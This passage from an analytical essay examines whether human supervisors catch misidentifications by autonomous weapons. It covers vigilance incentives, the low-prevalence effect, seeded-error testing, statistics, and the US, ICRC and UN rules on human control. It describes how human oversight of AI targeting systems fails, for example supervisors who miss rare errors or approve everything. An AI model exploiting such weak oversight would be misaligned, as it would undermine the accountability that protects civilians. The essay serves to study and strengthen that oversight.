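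Unfamiliar conditions can also make the sorting fail in the opposite way, if the weapon stays confident while its accuracy falls. Before an armed force adopts referral, it most needs to know how many errors the weapon makes when it is confident, and it cannot learn this by reviewing the referred cases.

### Rewards for looking carefully

Careful checking takes effort, and the supervisor of a reliable weapon seldom finds an error. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude from an economic analysis that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI systems make fewer errors, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An employer may then rationally delay using AI, leave it unsupervised, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Choosing a less reliable weapon would be perverse, because more wrong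 attacks would get through even if the supervisor caught a larger share of the errors.

According to the same analysis, AI with predictable weaknesses is preferable because people can concentrate on the cases where it is likely to fail. An armed force might therefore prefer a weapon that makes most of its errors in fog to one that makes the same number of errors at random.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. In the paper's model, a reviewer sees an AI system's answer and chooses how much effort to put into checking it. The employer cannot observe this effort, and it changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as p falls.

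Suppose a proper check takes effort that the supervisor values at 10 cents and has a 44% chance of catching an error. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the check raises the chance of a correct outcome by 0.044 percentage points. The supervisor would have to be paid at least $227 for each correct outcome to make the check worthwhile, or about $2.3 million over 10,000 engagements.

Yin and colleagues also show that every other payment scheme based only on accuracy has the same problem, although the minimum they prove for these schemes rises much more slowly. If the reviewer values every extra dollar equally, this minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so a tenfold improvement in the AI adds a fixed amount to it instead of multiplying it by ten.

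Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus for catching planted errors, which correspond to seeded errors in a weapon supervisor's task. The reward for effort then depends on the bonus and the number of seeds, not on the AI's own error rate. With 200 seeds among 10,200 engagements, a bonus of about $11.60 per seed caught would make the supervisor's effort worthwhile, for a total of roughly $1,000. This works only if supervisors can't recognise a seed without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's own past mistakes as seeds.

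However, the reviewers in this model never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A real supervisor could collect every bonus by vetoing everything, so an armed force would also have to deduct money for wrong vetoes. In the example, the ten real errors together do as much harm as 1,000 wrong vetoes. The 200 bonuses should therefore equal 1,000 deductions in total, which makes each deduction a fifth of a bonus. To compensate for the same effort, the bonus would have to rise to about $18 and the deduction would be $3.60. The total would still be about $1,000.

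Armed forces rarely pay supervisors for each engagement, but they can reward them with leave or promotion. They can also punish them, which isn't possible in the model because payments never fall below zero. Punishing every miss would be unjust, since even attentive supervisors miss errors, and supervisors would learn to stop any engagement that looked slightly odd.

Using a different model, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, find a related problem, which is that AI makes satisfactory work so much easier that employers have to pay more to get better work. Both models assume that people weigh effort against reward and that more effort would solve the problem. Neither assumption fits the low-prevalence effect very well, because the effect also appears in people who are trying.

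In experiments with actual rewards, making rare targets worth more improved performance modestly. Hadjipanayi and her colleagues ran four online experiments with 36 people in each. Participants kept three possible targets in mind and searched under a time limit for whichever one might appear. In the experiments with rewards, they earned points towards a £25 lottery. They found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them when rarer targets earned more points than when all targets earned the same. But rarity still affected performance more than reward did. The stakes were small, so larger rewards might help more. Results from earlier experiments with a single target conflict. Hadjipanayi and her colleagues cite one in which higher rewards restored the detection of rare targets and two with contradictory results.

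High stakes alone evidently don't prevent people from missing rare errors. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that people miss even very dangerous hazards more often when they are rare. This weakens the suggestion by Nakashima and colleagues that radiologists resist the effect because they know which abnormalities are serious. A supervisor who knows that an error could kill civilians may still miss it.

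### Choosing the supervisors

Some people are much better than others at finding rare things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an experiment by Schwark, Sandry and Dolgov in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

The students in the study averaged 40% (hits minus false alarms) when targets were rare. These scores correlated with their scores on the short test with common targets. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the strength of that correlation suggests that the top tenth on the short test would average about 65% on rare targets. Selecting weapon supervisors with such a test would probably help less, because both of the study's tests used the same letters, whereas an armed force would have to predict how well people recognise errors it has never seen.

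The students also took tests of visual memory, sustained attention and control of attention, and filled in a personality questionnaire. Adding these three tests and introversion to the short search test raises the share of variation explained from about 45% to more than 50%, a modest gain for about 40 minutes of extra testing. Introversion is the least convincing of these measures, because the simple correlation between extraversion and rare-target scores was only −0.12.

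Students who did well found more targets without raising more false alarms, which few other remedies achieve. They also tended to search longer, as rare-target scores correlated at 0.79 with how long students looked before answering "absent". Age may matter too. Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, found that rarity harmed performance less as people got older, which is a reason not to reserve the job for young operators with quick reactions.

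People who search patiently are a good choice for supervising strikes that can wait. They may lose most of their advantage when they have only ten seconds to stop a missile launch, so candidates should take the test under the deadline they will face on duty.

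## How to test whether human supervision works as a safeguard

To learn what share of a weapon's errors its supervisors stop, an armed force has to count both the errors they caught and the errors they missed. The missed errors are much harder to count.

### Why records of use are not enough

Real engagements produce errors too slowly to make a practical test. At 1 error in 1,000, it takes about 30,000 engagements to observe 30 errors. A supervisor who handles 50 a day would need 600 working days, or about three years. By then the weapon's software and its typical errors would probably have changed.

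Thirty supervisors could produce the same record in a month, but investigators may never discover the errors they missed. In the example, a supervisor with a d′ of 2 and the best criterion for 100-to-1 costs catches 4.4 of the ten errors and misses 5.6. If investigators discover half of the misses, the record will show 4.4 catches and 2.8 misses, an apparent catch rate of 61% instead of 44%. If they discover none, as will happen when an armed force never investigates its strikes, the apparent catch rate will be 100%.

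The number of catches is uncertain too, because after a veto the vehicle drives away and often nobody learns what it was. The same supervisor makes about 157 wrong vetoes, and an optimistic commander could count some of them as catches.

### A test with seeded errors

Seeded errors avoid both problems because the testers know the right answer to each one. A test could run as follows:

1. The armed force decides in advance how many errors to seed, what result counts as a pass, and how many wrong vetoes it will accept.
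2. Supervisors work full shifts at their usual pace, with their usual deadlines, radio traffic and other duties.
3. Testers insert errors about as rarely as supervisors meet them in service, at random times.
4. The errors are of several kinds, in the proportions in which the weapon makes them.
5. Testers record every catch, miss and wrong veto. A veto that comes after the weapon would have fired counts as a miss.

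With one seeded error per 1,000 real engagements, each of 30 supervisors would see one seeded error in a month of 20 working days. Together with the weapon's own errors, that would make about one error in 500 engagements, which is still rare. Spreading the 30 seeded errors across all the supervisors also shows how supervisors in general perform, whereas giving ten each to three people would show much more about those three than about their colleagues.

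If the armed force permanently adds one seeded misidentification per working day to keep supervisors alert, a test at that rate is realistic, and a single supervisor sees 30 of them in six weeks. The result applies only while the seeding continues, so a force that switches it off during attacks needs a separate test at the lower rate.

The test should use full-length shifts and include supervisors who have worked with the weapon for a year, because monitoring can get worse both during a shift and with experience. Supervisors may know that tests happen, but not on which days, because they will look harder on those days.

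The mix of errors in a test can greatly change the measured catch rate. Suppose supervisors catch 90% of school buses that the weapon labels as troop carriers, but only 30% of men with spades that it labels as riflemen. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 60%. If nine in ten of the weapon's actual errors are men with spades, the true rate is 36%. A small test also provides little information about any one kind of error. If thirty planted errors are split evenly among six kinds, there are only five of each. Even if supervisors miss all five of one kind, their true catch rate for it could be as high as 52%.

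Testers must count wrong vetoes because a supervisor who vetoes everything would catch every seeded error. Nearly all real engagements are correct, so testers can count every veto of a real engagement as wrong without investigating it. At the rates in the example, this overstates the number of wrong vetoes by less than 3%.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose the supervisors catch 20 of 30 seeded errors, or 67%. Luck affects such a small number, so the result needs a 95% confidence interval. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates it from the share caught, q, and the number of seeds, n:

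(q + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

If supervisors catch 20 out of 30 errors, the interval for their catch rate runs from about 49% to 81%, so they may miss anywhere from about a fifth to half of all errors. The table shows how much a larger test narrows the interval if they keep catching two-thirds.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Time for 30 supervisors, at one seed per 1,000 engagements |
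|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 49% to 81% | 1 month |
| 100 | 67 | 57% to 75% | 3.3 months |
| 300 | 200 | 61% to 72% | 10 months |

These intervals treat every seed as a separate trial. In the larger tests each supervisor sees several seeds, so the uncertainty about supervisors in general is somewhat greater.

An armed force may instead want to show that supervisors miss fewer than 5% of errors. To show this, the supervisors would have to catch all the errors in a test with 59 seeded errors. If their true miss rate were 5%, the chance of doing so by luck would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, just below the usual 5% limit. With 58 errors, the chance would be 5.1%. If the supervisors miss one error, the test needs 93 seeded errors in total, and if they miss two, 124.

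Good supervisors will often fail this test. A group that misses only 1% of errors has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59. The armed force may then want to try again, but repeated attempts make the test much weaker. A group that misses 5% has about a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The force should decide beforehand how many attempts it will allow, and report all of them.

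Requiring a miss rate below 5% may also be unreasonable. To achieve it, a supervisor with a d′ of 2 would have to stop about 36% of correct engagements. To achieve the same miss rate while stopping only 1.6%, they would need a d′ of about 3.8, which is hard to reach when the errors look much like real targets.

### Why a test full of errors overstates performance

Testing a supervisor on 59 errors and 59 correct identifications would take only about 20 minutes, but it would overestimate how many errors they catch at work. When half of the pictures contain errors, people expect errors and object readily. A supervisor with a d′ of 2 and no bias either way would catch 84% of the errors in the test. At work, where errors are rare, the same supervisor would catch 44% if they used the criterion that is best when a wrong attack is 100 times as bad as a wrong objection. An armed force that relied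 on the test would expect 1.6 wrong attacks in 10,000 engagements and get 5.6. The radiologists in Wolfe's hospital test showed a similar gap between a batch with many cancers and their ordinary work.

A short test with many misidentifications can still measure a supervisor's sensitivity (d′), which depends much less than their criterion (k) on how rare misidentifications are. Testers can then estimate the criterion from the supervisor's wrong vetoes in service, which are common enough for this purpose. Suppose a supervisor has a d′ of 2 in the short test and stops 0.5% of correct engagements in service. Their k is then about 2.58, and the formula for expected catches predicts that they will catch 28% of misidentifications.

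This estimate is easy enough to repeat every month. But a supervisor who hardly looks at the screen also makes few wrong vetoes, and will catch fewer errors than the formula predicts. Testers can detect this only by inserting rare errors into the supervisor's ordinary work.

### How to report the result

A catch rate alone does not show how many people the weapon will still attack by mistake, or how many legitimate shots the supervisors cost. Suppose the supervisors who caught 20 of 30 seeded errors also stopped 5.8% of correct engagements. The report on the test could then compare the weapon with and without them over 10,000 engagements:

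| | Weapon alone | With supervisors | 95% interval with supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks | 10 | 3.3 | 1.9 to 5.1 |
| Correct engagements stopped | 0 | 580 | – |
| Total cost, if a wrong attack counts 100 times as much as a lost shot | 1,000 | 913 | 772 to 1,092 |

Although the supervisors caught 67% of the misidentifications, the test has not shown that they are worth having. As the last row shows, they do more harm than good by this measure if the true catch rate is at the lower end of its interval. If they had caught 200 of 300, the same rate, the interval would be narrow enough to show that they are worth having.

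People who disagree about the ratio of 100 to 1 can compare their own ratio with the supervisors' results. These supervisors stop about 87 legitimate shots (range 72 to 119) for each wrong attack they prevent, so they are worth having only if preventing one wrong attack justifies losing about that many legitimate shots or more.

The weapon's error rate is also uncertain. If this rate was estimated from a single trial of 10,000 engagements, combining the extremes of its 95% interval with those of the catch rate gives a range of one to nine wrong attacks remaining after supervision. The report should also include cheaper alternatives, such as a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence is low.

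### What current rules require

Neither the US directive on autonomous weapons, nor the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, nor a UN draft from December 2025 requires measuring the share of misidentifications that human supervisors catch.

The 2023 US directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand. A force could include supervisors in these tests, but the directive does not require it to measure how many misidentifications they stop. The directive also exempts certain operator-supervised weapons from the senior review required for many other autonomous weapons. These weapons defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks by engaging equipment targets such as missiles. Supervision can therefore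 help exempt a weapon from senior review even if no one has measured how many misidentifications the supervisor catches.

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, but it does not define "effective" by a number. Its *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would restrict the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, and not civilian objects that an enemy has put to military use.

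A UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems wrote successive drafts of possible rules. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025 version) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", realistic simulations, training, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. It also says states should prevent and mitigate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The draft does not specify how a state should show that it has done this, so a lecture on automation bias might be enough.

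The experts adopted a revised version by consensus in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), this version affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but no longer mentions reliability, predictability, explainability or traceability. The chair's summary, in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, lists human judgement, risk mitigation and accountability among the agreed elements. Neither account mentions a required catch rate.

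*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the adopted text defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it is "capable of". A weapon that can select and attack targets unaided therefore seems to fall under the definition even if a supervisor approves every shot. That would stop states from avoiding the rules simply by adding a supervisor.

States disagree about what human judgement involves. Turkey said that the term creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also sought flexibility on human judgement, and that the text is not binding.

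The review conference in November gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They could use that time to require a test from any state that presents supervision as a safeguard. But the conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

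### Supervision, certification or prohibition

Many governments and campaigners want a person to be able to intervene. Austria told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. This view is reasonable because nobody can test a weapon in every situation it will meet, and a supervisor may know something its sensors cannot detect, such as a radio report of refugees on the road. A supervisor can also judge whether an attack on a correctly identified target would do too much harm to civilians.

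This safeguard is fairly weak against rare, scattered misidentifications. Even the best policy in the example lets more than half of them pass, and a real supervisor may do worse. The power to intervene is more useful when errors cluster, as in the snow, because one person who notices can switch the weapon off. But a rule that requires only the ability to intervene would permit a supervisor who approves everything without looking, since that person can also intervene.

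Some people also want human control so that someone remains responsible. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds, quoted in WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026), says that the commander remains accountable for the lawful use of force, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. Measuring the catch rate would make it fairer to hold the commander accountable, because a commander who knows, for example, that supervisors miss half of the weapon's errors can take responsibility for the decision to use it.

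In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. She argued that people should establish before use that a weapon performs well enough, because they are often poor at correcting it during an attack. The evidence on rare errors supports her doubts about supervisors. If engineers cut the weapon's error rate tenfold, it would make one wrong attack in 10,000 engagements without a supervisor, fewer than under any of the supervision arrangements in the earlier tables. There would also be no wrong vetoes.

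Certifiers face the same statistical problem as people who test supervisors. They need about 30,000 engagements without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. A computer can process 30,000 recorded pictures without getting tired, so the number is manageable, but making the pictures representative is much harder. Shaya's network failed on most pictures from new scenes, so a certificate based on familiar scenes would have been badly misleading. Certification therefore needs tests in unfamiliar conditions, limits on where the weapon may operate, and a new test after each significant software update. It can also cover the supervisors, if the certificate requires them to catch a certain share of errors.

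Others conclude that governments should ban some of these weapons and tightly limit the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit those that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to A News. A ban on weapons that target people would eliminate errors such as mistaking a man with a spade for a rifleman, because no permitted weapon would search for riflemen. But a weapon allowed to attack troop carriers could still mistake a school bus for one.

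Limits on where and when a weapon operates can protect the bus even if no supervisor notices anything. Suppose a weapon mistakes one harmless vehicle in 10,000 for a missile launcher. It will produce about ten false targets around a city where it scans 100,000 harmless vehicles, but only 0.1 on average in a stretch of desert where it scans 1,000. The December 2025 draft also suggests limiting how many engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. If the weapon in the snow had to stop for new authorisation after 20 engagements, it would make about two wrong attacks before stopping, and the person deciding whether it should continue would still need to find out that something had gone wrong.

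Opponents of a ban argue that it could lead to more deaths. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and says that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. Suppose the weapon misidentified 1 target in 1,000 and soldiers without it misidentified 1 in 100. In 10,000 engagements, there would be ten wrong attacks with the weapon and 100 without it. But an armed force that could attack faster and more cheaply might attack more often, and 100,000 engagements with the weapon would also produce 100 wrong attacks. A fair comparison therefore needs both error rates and the number of engagements, and states seldom publish any of these. The case for a total ban is weakest in missile defence at sea, where there are few civilians and the weapon may save a ship's crew. The ICRC's proposal would still permit weapons that shoot down missiles.

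Some people would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Hinds calls letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions a "moral red line" and says that better technology cannot fix this. The supervisor's catch rate is still relevant to her objection, because if supervisors approve nearly everything the weapon proposes, right or wrong, the algorithm is in practice making the decision.
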